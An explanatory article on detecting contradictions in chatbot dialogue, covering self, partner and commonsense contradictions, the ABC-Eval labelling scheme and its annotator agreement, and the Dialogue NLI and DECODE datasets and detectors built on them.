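# Detecting contradictions in dialogue: when a chatbot contradicts itself, its user or common sense

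## What counts as a self, partner or commonsense contradiction

Contradiction detection in dialogue is the natural language processing task of deciding whether a chatbot's latest message in a conversation conflicts with something it should agree with. Research on the task developed around open-domain chatbots, which chat about any topic rather than perform a specific task such as booking flights, and now extends to the large language models behind general assistants. In this field, an utterance is one message by one speaker, a response is an utterance by the chatbot, and a detector is a program that takes a conversation and a response and reports whether the response contains a contradiction.

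Researchers commonly distinguish three errors. A self-contradiction is a response that conflicts with something the same speaker said earlier, or with another part of the same response. A partner contradiction is a response that contradicts or misstates what the other speaker said, usually about themselves. A difference of opinion does not count, such as when the user loves opera and the chatbot hates it. A commonsense contradiction is a response that conflicts with everyday knowledge that nearly everyone shares, rather than with anything said in the conversation.

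Suppose a chatbot says it has never owned a pet. The user replies that she has a dog named Biscuit and asks what she and Biscuit could do on Saturday. Each of the following replies contains exactly one of the three types of contradiction.

| Possible reply | Error | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| "Try the beach. My old dog loved it there." | Self-contradiction | The chatbot's remark that it has never owned a pet |
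| "Visit the shelter and choose a dog, since you have no pets." | Partner contradiction | The user's remark that she has a dog |
| "Take Biscuit to the lake. Dogs breathe under water, so he can stay down for hours." | Commonsense contradiction | Nothing in the conversation, only what people know about dogs |

To catch the beach reply, a detector needs a record of the chatbot's own claims, and enough understanding to see that "my old dog" implies having owned one. (Software owns no dogs, of course. Social chatbots often talk as if they were people with jobs and families, and the check for self-contradiction asks only whether the invented life hangs together.)

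Judging the shelter reply requires a record of the user's claims and of who made each claim. If the user says "I have a dog" and the chatbot answers "I don't have a dog", there is no contradiction, because each "I" refers to a different speaker. The chatbot would contradict the user if it answered "you don't have a dog". Chatbots themselves lose track of which speaker is which, a mistake that researchers call role confusion.

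The conversation contains no sentence to compare with the lake reply, because nobody has mentioned how dogs breathe. The detector needs outside knowledge, and it must first identify which fact is relevant.

### How strict a contradiction has to be

Real cases are messier than the Biscuit example. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) includes a test conversation with BlenderBot 2, a chatbot from 2021. The user mentions a gathering with friends from church. BlenderBot 2 replies that it hasn't been to church "in a long time" and asks how long the user has been going. The user answers that it has been many years, and BlenderBot 2 then doubts that it has "ever been to a church service" in its life. The paper nevertheless presents the conversation as an example of competent multi-turn chat, beside one from a much weaker system.

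Most readers will call this a self-contradiction, although strictly speaking, someone who has never been to church has also not been in a long time. The earlier remark conflicts with the later one only because it leads a listener to believe that the speaker has been to church before. Researchers differ on whether that is enough to count as a contradiction.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) has one of the strictest definitions, written for contradictions within a single answer. The two passages must concern the same object under the same conditions and at the same time, and they cannot both be true. The answer must also assert both, without withdrawing one or offering it as an alternative. The church remarks would probably fail this test. The last condition matters in any conversation because it lets a chatbot say "sorry, I misspoke" and correct itself without being marked as contradictory.

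*RankJudge* (2026), a generator of synthetic test conversations, uses a broader definition. Its instructions for planting a self-contradiction rule out plain reversals and call for a shifted qualifier, so that a "primary factor" in one turn becomes "one of several factors" in a later one. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, also define contradiction broadly, including any response that is extremely implausible given what the speaker has already shared. In one of their conversations, the chatbot has not heard of a singer, the user recommends her latest album, and the chatbot immediately calls it amazing and praises its distinct sound. The chatbot could have listened to the album between messages, but that is too implausible to believe.

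That possibility of an innocent explanation is a general difficulty. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) gives a model two statements that a judge model has deemed contradictory and has it write an explanation under which the second follows from the first. Where the model succeeds, the original label depended on an unstated assumption. Chatbots also produce such cases without being prompted to. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, give the example of a speaker who had a promising interview today and then thinks it went well because "they called me back to set up an interview". The story makes sense if the call was about a second interview, but not if it was about the same one.

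### Where the three categories come from

The threefold division goes back to *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021), which merged two lists of chatbot errors from 2015. The theory-driven list had 16 types of error and was based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation, which concern quantity, quality, relevance and manner. The data-driven list came from more than 1,500 comments that researchers had written about faulty responses, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 17 groups. Both lists had a category for violations of common sense and another for contradictions, but they did not divide contradictions by whose statement the chatbot had contradicted.

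The merged taxonomy has 17 types, including self-contradiction, contradiction of the conversational partner, and lack of common sense, each with an example translated from Japanese. In the self-contradiction example, a chatbot says it has just joined a company in Nagoya, then says it is a housewife when asked about the job. In the partner example, a user says they like the Central League, one of Japan's two baseball leagues, and the chatbot replies, "Oh, you don't like central league." In the common-sense example, a user proposes heat stroke as a topic and the chatbot answers that heat stroke is good.

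Higashinaka and his co-authors also counted how often each type of error occurred. Self-contradiction made up at most 2.3% of the error labels in three older systems, but 27% and 12% in two neural chatbots, including a Japanese version of BlenderBot. The newer percentages are imprecise because they come from only ten conversations per chatbot, but the increase is plausible. The older systems often ignored the user's question or made remarks with no discernible point, and people can notice a self-contradiction only when a chatbot's remarks make some sense.

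Finch and colleagues used this taxonomy as the main source for ABC-Eval, their scheme for labelling chatbot behaviour, and the three labels spread through that scheme. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) still uses them as separate error types. In its tests of automatically generated error definitions, self-contradiction kept its name, but partner contradiction was labelled "Misunderstanding" and commonsense contradiction "Inconsistent Reasoning", which suggests that not everyone would draw the boundaries in the same place.

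Sato and colleagues make only one distinction, between conflicts with facts outside the ongoing dialogue and conflicts with the preceding conversation. An example of the second kind is a speaker who says "I like tennis" and, when asked how often they play, replies that they don't like tennis. Self and partner contradictions both belong to this kind. Conflicts with common sense count as conflicts with outside facts, and so, less obviously, do conflicts with personas, the short character descriptions that developers give some chatbots before a conversation starts. If a chatbot with a vegetarian persona praises a steak, this scheme says it has contradicted an outside fact, whereas under the threefold division into self, partner and commonsense contradictions, it has not contradicted itself unless it has already told the user that it is a vegetarian.

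The two-way division is useful for building a detector because it separates the conflicts a program can find by reading the transcript from those it cannot. But it is too coarse for repairing a chatbot. Forgetting what the chatbot said and forgetting what the user said are different faults, and a fix for one may do nothing for the other.

Research on large language models uses a similar set of three categories, but they only partly match self, partner and commonsense contradictions. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) and *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) both sort hallucinations into conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own context, and with facts. The context category is close to self-contradiction. The input category is much broader than partner contradiction. In Ren et al.'s example, a user asks how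 to make amphetamine and the model describes what amphetamine is, which fails to answer the request but contradicts nothing the user said. The fact category does not separate common sense from encyclopedic knowledge.

### Common sense and encyclopedic fact

The 2021 taxonomy separates "lack of common sense" from "wrong information", such as a chatbot saying that Bob Dylan was a member of the Beatles. Higashinaka and colleagues found that adding the "wrong information" type helped labellers agree far more on utterances they would otherwise have scattered among lack of common sense and various kinds of irrelevance.

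Finch and colleagues kept the separation and stated it as a difference between common knowledge and "encyclopedic or expert knowledge". The line therefore depends on how many people know a thing, rather than on what the thing is about. Their 2023 paper's test for a commonsense contradiction is whether a vast majority of people would agree that the response doesn't make sense. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot congratulates a student on living in a dormitory called MLAO, "the largest in chicago", and ChatGPT wrongly marks this as a commonsense contradiction on the ground that Chicago has no such dormitory. Even if that's true, hardly anyone could know it without looking it up, so the claim belongs under incorrect fact.

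Some facts are hard to classify as either common sense or specialist knowledge. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) has a footnote to its title explaining that dolphins are mammals. Most adults know this but many small children don't, so a labeller has to guess what the vast majority of people would say. The answer can also vary by place, since what everyone in Japan knows about baseball's Central League is specialist knowledge in Norway.

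The heat stroke example raises a different problem, because "Heat stroke is good" is a value judgement and "common knowledge" describes such cases less well. The 2021 definition deliberately includes opinions that the great majority reject. The distinction between common sense and fact still matters for anyone building a detector, because the two kinds of knowledge are found in different places. Any encyclopedia has an entry on Bob Dylan, but few texts state that a dog cannot breathe under water.

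### From sentence pairs to a detector

Most early detectors used methods from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another, the hypothesis. Given the premise "I have a dog named Biscuit", the hypothesis "I have a pet" is an entailment because it must be true if the premise is. "I have never had a pet" is a contradiction, and "I live near a park" is neutral. A trained classifier gives each of the three labels a probability, such as 0.04 for entailment, 0.90 for contradiction and 0.06 for neutral.

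To apply this to dialogue, a detector treats an earlier utterance as the premise and the response as the hypothesis. Nie and colleagues merged entailment and neutral into a single label, non-contradiction, because a detector only has to find conflicts. In the example above, the merged label would get 0.10. This method suits self-contradiction best, since "I" means the same speaker in both texts. Partner contradiction requires first working out who the pronouns refer to, and for commonsense contradiction the conversation supplies no premise.

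Nie and colleagues also defined the detection task formally. The input is a list of utterances *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, the last of which is the response to check. The output is a number *y*, which is 1 if the response contradicts anything earlier in the conversation and 0 if it does not. Preferably, the output also includes the positions of the contradicted utterances. In the conversation about Biscuit, *u*₀ is the chatbot's remark that it has never owned a pet, *u*₁ is the user's message about her dog, and *u*₂ is the reply. The right output is *y* = 1 with position 0 as evidence for the beach reply, *y* = 1 with position 1 for the shelter reply, and *y* = 0 for the lake reply, which conflicts with nothing in the conversation. A commonsense detector can take the same input, but it checks the response against common sense, so it has no earlier utterance to point to.

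### Scoring a detector

If 50 of 1,000 responses contain a self-contradiction, the base rate, the share of all responses with the error, is 5%. Suppose a detector flags 80 responses, and 30 of them contain a self-contradiction. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 30/80, or 37.5%. Its recall, the share of real errors that it flags, is 30/50, or 60%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.375 × 0.60 / (0.375 + 0.60), or about 46%. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 verdicts that are right, is 93%, but a program that never flags anything would score 95%.

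In 2023, Finch and colleagues tested Nie and colleagues' contradiction detector on 1,634 responses from real conversations with chatbots. For self-contradiction, its accuracy was 86.6%, but its precision was 22.8%, its recall 49.1% and its F1 31.1%. Human labellers had flagged about 100 of the responses, so a detector that never flagged any would have been about 94% accurate.

The problem doesn't show up in many test sets because their makers balance them. Half the conversations in each of Nie and colleagues' main test sets end in a contradiction. If the imaginary detector judged 500 contradictory and 500 sound responses, with the same tendencies as before, it would catch 300 contradictions and raise about 26 false alarms. Its precision would rise from 37.5% to 92% only because contradictions make up a larger share of the responses.

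Contradictions within a conversation can be very rare in real use. Ren and colleagues labelled 800 replies by language models to real users in 2023 and found 157 conflicts with facts but only 9 with the model's own context, about 1%. Each conversation had two questions and two answers, which gave the models less earlier material to contradict than a longer conversation would.

All these scores treat the human labels as correct, but people disagree. Annotator agreement measures how often people who label the same responses independently give the same labels. Suppose two labellers read the same 100 responses and each flags 10, including 5 that both flag. They agree on 90 responses (the 5 that both flagged and the 85 that neither did), but two people flagging 10% at random would be expected to agree on 82%. The statistic kappa corrects for this chance agreement: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) is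 about 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Published agreement values are often in that range. Sato and colleagues report averages between 0.41 and 0.47 for groups of three workers judging whether a response contradicted an earlier utterance. Higashinaka and colleagues' experts reached 0.57 when choosing among all 17 error types, compared with 0.19 for the theory-driven list and 0.36 for the data-driven one. In the example with 100 responses, if one labeller's flags are treated as the truth, the other labeller's precision, recall and F1 are all 50%, barely above the imaginary detector's F1.

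## How people label the three errors and how far the labels are distinct

The fullest set of human labels for self, partner and commonsense contradictions comes from ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation), which Finch and colleagues built to measure how often a chatbot makes particular mistakes. Researchers had mostly asked people to rate a whole conversation from 1 to 5 for qualities such as consistency, or to pick the more consistent of two conversations. A low consistency score doesn't show which response went wrong, or how. ABC-Eval's labellers answer yes-or-no questions about every chatbot response, such as whether it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier. The share of yes answers to a question is the rate of that error.

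### Conversations, labels and labellers

Forty-six undergraduates held 400 conversations with four chatbots, 100 with each. The conversations had no set topic and averaged about 30 messages, half of them by the chatbot. Students could invent details about themselves if they didn't want to share real ones. Invented details don't make the labels less accurate, because a partner contradiction depends on what the user said, true or not.

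The chatbots date from 2020 and 2021. BlenderBot 2 is a general-purpose neural chatbot, BART-FiD-RAG looks up documents before answering, and Emora follows hand-written rules. Blender-Decode produces several candidate replies and picks the one that a classifier rates least contradictory. Finch and colleagues tried two other chatbots but dropped them because neither could keep up a conversation. One of them answered a question about its job with "I am sure you will do great!" The error rates therefore describe some of the better systems of their time.

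ABC-Eval splits its 16 labels, which cover good and neutral behaviour as well as errors, into eight tasks that labellers do separately. One task covers self-contradiction, partner contradiction and redundancy (needless repetition of information). Commonsense contradiction has its own task.

The labellers were 125 experienced workers at SurgeHQ, an annotation company that chose them for good work on earlier projects. Before starting a task, each worker labelled three practice conversations and saw, after each one, which answers were wrong and why. The third conversation was also a test, and for the tasks with the three contradiction labels, a worker who got three or more responses wrong could not go on. To measure agreement, Finch and colleagues then had a second worker label each of 100 randomly chosen conversations.

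They had also hoped to use students and workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. In a trial with five conversations, only the SurgeHQ workers finished all eight tasks within two weeks. Too few students took part, and too few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training. This may be partly because both groups earned about $10 an hour, half the SurgeHQ rate. The yes-or-no labels therefore come from one carefully selected group. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) compares groups of evaluators on the same 400 conversations, but it uses ratings and pairwise choices, so it doesn't show whether other people would flag the same contradictions.

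The method is also slow. Labelling one conversation with all 16 labels took a median of 26 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for rating it on eight scales.

### Why the designers split the work into small tasks

In the first of three pilots, students had to keep a long list of labels in mind at once. Finch's doctoral dissertation, *Enriching Open-Domain Dialogue Models with Predictive Social Commonsense* (2024), describes a single task with 17 labels, while the original paper describes three tasks of four to nine labels each, done in one sitting. Either way, the students found it too much, and their agreement was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of 0.18.

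For the second pilot, the designers split the labelling into six smaller tasks by topic, and alpha rose to 0.49. A labeller looking only for inconsistency has fewer definitions to remember. But the second group of labellers also had a larger share of graduate students. Among graduate students alone, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50, so the change in labellers seems to explain much of the apparent gain.

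Even the smaller gain is uncertain, because the first figure for graduate students comes from four people and two conversations, the second comes from four people and six conversations, and the designers revised their instructions in between. The students' complaints about the workload are probably as good a reason for the split as the numbers.

The evidence for training is weaker still. In the third pilot, four undergraduates trained on practice conversations and then reached an alpha of 0.43. Excluding those who did badly in practice raised it only to 0.45. Finch and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small to show whether the difference is meaningful.

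### Where one label ends and another begins

Finch and colleagues state the boundaries most clearly in their follow-up study, in which they asked ChatGPT to assign the same labels. They rewrote the labellers' instructions for ChatGPT, adding detail and removing points that the model seemed to misunderstand, so the wording differs from what the SurgeHQ workers read.

Under the rewritten rules, a factual mistake alone does not count as a self-contradiction. A chatbot that calls Sydney the capital of Australia has contradicted itself only if it also named Canberra as the capital.

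In general, a response is a partner contradiction if it gives the impression that the chatbot has forgotten or misremembered what the user said. The label covers denials of what the user said, assumptions about the user that the chatbot could not know to be true, implausible inferences about the user, and questions about the user that the conversation has already answered. Differences of opinion or circumstances do not count, so a chatbot can claim to have no children when the user has two.

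The commonsense definition is the loosest. It covers conflicts with common knowledge, unfounded assumptions, questions with obvious answers, and replies that are "highly illogical or self-contradictory". It excludes replies that are merely off-topic or have no clear meaning. In an example from Finch's dissertation, a chatbot says it is building a model plane, adds that the model is life-size, and then says it will give the plane to its brother, who hates planes. The dissertation marks both the life-size model and the gift as commonsense contradictions, although they are unusual but not impossible.

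Several parts of these definitions cover the same ground:

| Part of a definition | Label it belongs to | Other labels that can cover the same response |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly illogical or self-contradictory" replies | Commonsense contradiction | Self-contradiction |
| Unfounded assumptions | Commonsense contradiction | Partner contradiction, if the assumption is about the user |
| Questions whose answer is already obvious | Commonsense contradiction | Partner contradiction, redundancy |
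| Questions about the user that the user has already answered | Partner contradiction | Redundancy |

A real response can fit more than one label. In one conversation, a user mentions having a younger brother, and a few messages later the chatbot asks, "Are you older than your brother?" The ChatGPT study discusses this as redundancy. By the rules above, it is also a partner contradiction, since the user has already given the answer, and arguably a commonsense contradiction, since anyone with a younger brother is older than him.

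In another conversation, the user says they have no trip planned, and the chatbot wishes them a wonderful trip. The study discusses this as a commonsense contradiction because people don't wish each other well on trips that don't exist. But the reply also contradicts what the user said one message earlier, so it is clearly a partner contradiction too.

ABC-Eval allows for these overlaps, because a response can receive any number of labels. They become a problem when someone wants only one label per response, or wants to know which fault to fix. They also affect automatic labelling. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model in 2024, often confused commonsense contradiction with ABC-Eval's "uninterpretable" label, which is meant for responses that are hard to understand. The paper attributes this confusion to overlapping definitions too. A response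 that conflicts with common knowledge may seem to make no sense, so it is hard to tell which label applies.

### How common the errors are

Finch and colleagues found commonsense contradictions in about 15 to 20% of the chatbots' responses. They report about 5% for self-contradictions, partner contradictions and redundancies, which makes sense only if each occurs at that rate. Finch's dissertation gives about 10% for self and partner contradictions, presumably combined. A conversation with about 15 chatbot responses would typically contain two or three commonsense contradictions, and somewhat more than half of such conversations would contain a self-contradiction if the errors were spread evenly.

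The ChatGPT study reports more exact counts for the 108 conversations (1,634 responses) that two people labelled. On average, a labeller flagged 101 responses (6%) as self-contradictions, 151 (9%) as partner contradictions and 333 (20%) as commonsense contradictions. Partner contradictions were therefore clearly more common in this subset than the rounded figure of 5%.

These rates depend on the systems and the kind of conversation. Ren and colleagues labelled much shorter conversations, in which the closest equivalent of self-contradiction had a rate of only about 1%.

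### How far two labellers agree

Finch and colleagues conclude that most of their yes-or-no labels are more reliable than 1-to-5 ratings, but the three contradiction labels are among the less reliable ones. The original paper shows agreement for each label only in a chart, where commonsense contradiction ranks 12th of the 16 labels, partner contradiction 13th and self-contradiction 15th, ahead only of "uninterpretable".

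The values can be calculated from the ChatGPT study, which treats one labeller's answers as the truth and scores the other's against them. When two people answer yes or no, alpha is almost exactly the F1 for the yes answers plus the F1 for the no answers, minus 1. For self-contradiction, this gives 0.443 + 0.963 − 1, or about 0.41. The same calculation ranks all nine of the study's labels in the same order as the chart, which suggests it is right. The last two columns of the table below also follow from the study's figures.

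| Label | Average share of responses flagged | F1 between two labellers | Alpha (calculated) | Flagged by both | Flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 6% | 44% | 0.41 | 3% | 10% |
| Partner contradiction | 9% | 49% | 0.44 | 5% | 14% |
| Commonsense contradiction | 20% | 56% | 0.44 | 11% | 29% |
| Redundancy | 8% | 59% | 0.55 | 5% | 11% |
| Incorrect fact | 7% | 68% | 0.65 | 5% | 10% |

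People agree about equally well on the three kinds of contradiction. Commonsense contradiction has the highest F1 mainly because it is the most common, so more of the agreement on it is due to chance. The remaining differences in alpha, which ranges from 0.41 to 0.44, are too small to mean much.

It is odd that labellers agree least on self-contradiction, because they can check for it by reading the transcript, whereas a commonsense error depends on what they think everyone knows. One likely reason is that the contradicted statement may be many messages back, where a labeller can miss it. But labellers agree better on redundancy, which also requires remembering the conversation, so memory is probably not the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that two careful readers can differ on which claims are "extremely implausible" enough to count.

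Disagreement between labellers makes the error rates much less certain than they look. The self-contradiction rate is about 3% if both labellers must see the contradiction, and about 10% if one is enough. For commonsense contradictions, the same two rules give 11% and 29%. Anyone comparing a chatbot's error rate with these figures needs to know which rule produced them, because the rule can affect the rate more than differences between chatbots do.

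### Whether each label adds something of its own

Two labels can have different definitions and still carry the same information. Finch and colleagues tested for this by using the labels to predict the students' opinions of their conversations. Each student had rated the overall quality of every conversation from 1 to 5 and, after each pair, picked the better one. The labels came from SurgeHQ workers, so one person's general impression of a conversation could not affect both the labels and the ratings.

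They first analyzed each label separately. For each conversation, they calculated the share of responses with a given error, then used linear regression to find the straight line that best predicts the quality rating from that share. They measured the fit by R², the fraction of the variation in ratings that the line accounts for. For the choices between two conversations, they used logistic regression to predict which one the student preferred from the difference in error shares, leaving out pairs where the student had no preference, which left 184.

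Conversations with more contradictions tended to get worse ratings. Commonsense contradiction was one of the strongest predictors, and Finch's dissertation puts partner contradiction in the same group. Judging by the scale of the published chart, though, even the best label on its own accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings.

To find out what each label adds to the rest, Finch and colleagues put all 16 into one regression and removed them one by one, each time choosing the label whose removal weakened the regression least. The labels removed last carry information that the others lack. The table ranks the labels in reverse order of removal, with 1 for the last one removed. It also shows how well each label distinguished the chatbots in a separate test.

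| Label | Rank for predicting ratings (of 16) | Rank for predicting choices (of 16) | Pairs of chatbots separated at the 0.05 level (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Partner contradiction | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| Commonsense contradiction | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Redundancy | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Self-contradiction does well on every measure, even though labellers agree poorly on it. Partner contradiction predicts quality well on its own but adds little or nothing once the regression includes the other labels. The most likely explanation is that a chatbot that forgets what the user said also repeats questions, ignores remarks and seems unsympathetic. ABC-Eval has a label for each of those behaviours, so those labels would already account for most of the displeasure that forgetting causes.

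This doesn't make partner contradiction the same error as redundancy. The regressions use totals for whole conversations, so one label can substitute for another as a predictor even if the two never fall on the same response. The exact ranks are also uncertain, since 184 pairs of conversations are few for ranking 16 related predictors. Finch and colleagues kept partner contradiction among the nine labels they considered most informative.

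### Telling chatbots apart

Finch and colleagues compared four chatbots in pairs, using 32 conversations per chatbot. For each of the six pairs and each label, they tested whether the two chatbots' error rates differed significantly at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

Self-contradiction labels showed a significant difference between chatbots in five of the six pairs, at both the 0.05 and 0.01 levels. Ratings of "consistency" from 1 to 5 showed one in only two pairs at the 0.05 level, whether people rated single responses or whole conversations. Asking whether a chatbot contradicts itself is therefore a much better way to find differences between chatbots than asking how consistent it is.

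Commonsense contradiction separated two pairs at the 0.05 level and one at the 0.01 level. Partner contradiction separated one pair at the 0.05 level and none at the 0.01 level. That one result could easily be chance, because six independent tests at the 0.05 level have about a 26% probability of producing at least one false positive.

A low count can mean that a label is too noisy to reveal differences between chatbots, or that the chatbots differed little. Finch and colleagues note that their four chatbots may have had similar rates of partner contradiction by coincidence, in which case the test underestimates how well that label can distinguish chatbots. Their selection of chatbots makes this more plausible. They included Blender-Decode specifically because its makers had designed it to avoid inconsistency, so there was a good chance that the chatbots would differ in self-contradiction,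 but they chose none of the four for its ability to remember the user.

### How often the labels fall on the same response

The most direct way to test whether the labels are distinct would be to count how often two of them are applied to the same response, but nobody appears to have published that count. Finch's dissertation comes closest, with the remark that self and partner contradictions "often reveal commonsense errors as well", because everyone knows that two things that exclude each other cannot both be true. It gives no number for "often". Taken literally, the argument would make almost every contradiction a commonsense contradiction.

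*Towards Automated Error Discovery* cannot settle the question because it assigns exactly one error to each response, a simplification it lists among its limitations. Its version of the ABC-Eval data has 394 errors, including 72 commonsense contradictions, 18 self-contradictions and only 10 partner contradictions. In the 1,634 responses that two people labelled, by contrast, partner contradictions outnumbered self-contradictions by three to two. Some partner contradictions may have been given a different label because they often qualify for more than one, but with numbers this small, the way the responses were selected could also explain the difference.

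The published totals imply that at least 81 of the 333 commonsense flags, about a quarter, belong to responses flagged as neither self nor partner contradictions. The self and partner flags total 252, so even if no response received both, they could cover at most 252 of the responses flagged for commonsense. The totals don't rule out that every self or partner contradiction was also flagged as a commonsense contradiction.

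Finch and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could count how often the labels overlap. The result would need careful interpretation, because commonsense contradiction was a separate task and its flags will often come from a different person than the flags for self and partner contradiction. When one labeller flags a response as a self-contradiction, a second labeller looking for the same error flags it only about 44% of the time. If 40% of self-contradictions also carried a commonsense flag, that overlap would be nearly as high as the agreement between two people applying a single label, even though it might look modest.

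## Detecting self-contradiction by comparing pairs of utterances

Early work on detecting self-contradiction relied mainly on NLI classifiers. Two datasets, Dialogue NLI (2018) and DECODE (2020), shaped this work. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) still begins its review of earlier research with them.

### Dialogue NLI and personal facts

A classifier needs many labelled sentence pairs to learn from, and the NLI datasets of the time were poorly suited to chat. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) tested a classifier trained on a well-known dataset of image captions. It labelled only 47% of their dialogue pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 35%.

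They therefore built a dataset from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers played characters described by a few short sentences. They had workers reduce each of the 10,832 persona sentences to a triple of subject, relation and object, rather than label pairs directly. For example, "I have a pet dog" became (I, have_pet, dog). Workers chose the relation from a list of about 60, most of them about jobs, homes, family, possessions, tastes and looks.

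A program then attached the triples to utterances. For each persona sentence, it searched the utterances of speakers who had that sentence in their persona. It attached the triple if an utterance contained the object, here "dog", or if the utterance and the persona sentence used very similar words. Simple rules turned the triples into labels:

| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Both sentences have the same triple | Preparing for chess tournaments; liking chess |
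| Neutral | One sentence has no triple, both facts belong to one persona, or the relations are independent | Owning a car; having pets |
| Contradiction | The relation changes to an opposing one | Disliking cooking; liking cooking |
| Contradiction | The object changes to an incompatible one | Being short; being tall |
| Contradiction | A number changes | Three sisters; four sisters |

The rules produced 310,110 training pairs, plus 16,500 for validation and 16,500 for testing. About 71% of the contradictions in the training data came from changing the object.

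Three people then labelled every test pair, and Welleck and colleagues made a cleaner test set from the pairs where at least two of them agreed with the rule's label. Only 75% of the pairs qualified. The share was highest for changed numbers, at 88%, and was 67% for changed objects. Some object changes are doubtful because both facts can be true. For example, the rules treat any two professions as contradictory, although some people have two jobs.

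Welleck and colleagues deliberately accept such cases. They count two utterances as contradictory if the same character would be unlikely to say both, so "I'm a lawyer" contradicts "I'm a doctor", though not by the strictest definitions in the field.

The best classifier tested, a neural network called ESIM, scored 88.2% on the full test set and 92.5% on the cleaner one. These scores imply that ESIM also gave the rules' label to about 75% of the pairs that had failed the human check. It had learned the rules well, including in many cases where people disagree with the label.

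Researchers still use Dialogue NLI to check whether chatbots keep to their personas, usually by further training newer language models on its pairs. *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) reports 88.9% accuracy with BERT, and *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering* (2024) reports 93.3% with the large version of RoBERTa, a similar model. If those scores are for the full test set, part of the improvement may come from imitating the labelling rules more closely.

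The dataset has two limits that a better classifier cannot remove. Its relations cover little besides personal facts, and its sentence pairs cannot capture contradictions that depend on more than two sentences.

### How DECODE was made

Nie and colleagues wanted contradictions of any kind for their dataset, DECODE (dialogue contradiction detection), so they asked crowd workers to write them. The workers read the start of a two-person conversation from one of four existing collections, then added one or two utterances so that the last one contradicted something its speaker had said earlier. They also marked every earlier utterance involved in the contradiction as evidence.

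In one example, a speaker hopes the other speaker will stay in touch with some old friends. Two turns later, the same speaker advises, "You should forget about them and go on with your life." Dialogue NLI has no relation for advice, so its rules could not have produced this pair.

Workers had to classify five test conversations correctly before writing anything. Each could contribute at most 20 examples, so the 17,713 contradictory conversations come from at least 886 people.

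Three other workers then checked 6,313 of the contradictions. All three accepted 4,121 of them (65%), two accepted another 19%, and nearly 8% were accepted by none. (The published table gives 6,214 for the unanimous cases, but its percentages fit only 4,121.) So even when someone tries to write a contradiction, about a third of the time at least one of three readers doesn't accept it.

The validation and test sets contain only the unanimous cases, while the training set contains unverified ones. Nie and colleagues added an equal number of conversations without a contradiction, sampled from the same four collections and matched for length. This gave 27,184 conversations for training, 4,026 for validation and 4,216 for testing.

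Because people wrote all of these contradictions, Nie and colleagues also collected a test set of 764 human-bot conversations. Workers chatted with a range of chatbots, including versions of BlenderBot, and marked any self-contradictions. In some conversations, they had instructions to goad the chatbot into contradicting itself. Three more people checked each label. Half of the conversations end in a contradiction by the chatbot. In one, the chatbot says it is "a stay at home mom" but, when the user asks how many children it has, says it doesn't have any yet.

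### The two detectors

Nie and colleagues compared two detectors built on the same language models. In both, a trained classifier *f* takes an earlier text and a response and gives the probability that the response contradicts the text. The detectors differ in what they use as the earlier text.

The whole-history detector joins all earlier utterances into one text, with a marker before each to show who is speaking:

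*ŷ* = *f*([*u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁], *u*ₙ)

The pairwise detector takes only the set *S* of earlier utterances by the speaker of *u*ₙ. It compares each of them with *u*ₙ separately and keeps the highest probability:

*ŷ* = max { *f*(*u*ᵢ, *u*ₙ) : *u*ᵢ ∈ *S* }

Both detectors report a contradiction if *ŷ* is above 0.5.

In one of the test conversations, between two speakers here called Ann and Ben, Ann was disgusted by some food, and Ben asks what kind. Ann says it was Brussels sprouts and liver, and Ben replies, "Oh, disgusting." Ann adds that she couldn't take a single bite, and Ben says that sprouts and liver sound delicious. The pairwise detector compares this last remark with each of Ben's two earlier ones. If it gave a probability of contradiction of 0.03 for his question and 0.95 for "Oh, disgusting," it would take the higher value and report a contradiction.

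The detector also uses the separate probabilities to locate the conflict, returning as evidence every earlier utterance whose probability exceeds a second threshold. Nie and colleagues report 87.9% precision and 87.2% recall for this evidence on the main test set. The detector got both the verdict and the exact set of evidence right in 80.9% of the conversations.

### What the pairwise detector cannot see

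The pairwise detector cannot find partner contradictions, because *S* leaves out everything the other speaker said. Adding the user's utterances to *S* would cause false alarms, because the classifier treats "I" as the same person in both texts.

Leaving out the other speaker's utterances can also hide self-contradictions. Suppose a user asks whether the chatbot has children, the chatbot answers "No", and it later mentions its son. The detector compares "No" with the remark about the son without the user's question. Nie and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with pronouns that refer to something the other speaker brought up.

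Some contradictions also depend on more than one earlier utterance. A chatbot might say that Tom is its only brother, then that Tom lives in Peru, and finally that its brother lives next door. The last remark is compatible with each of the other two but not with both together.

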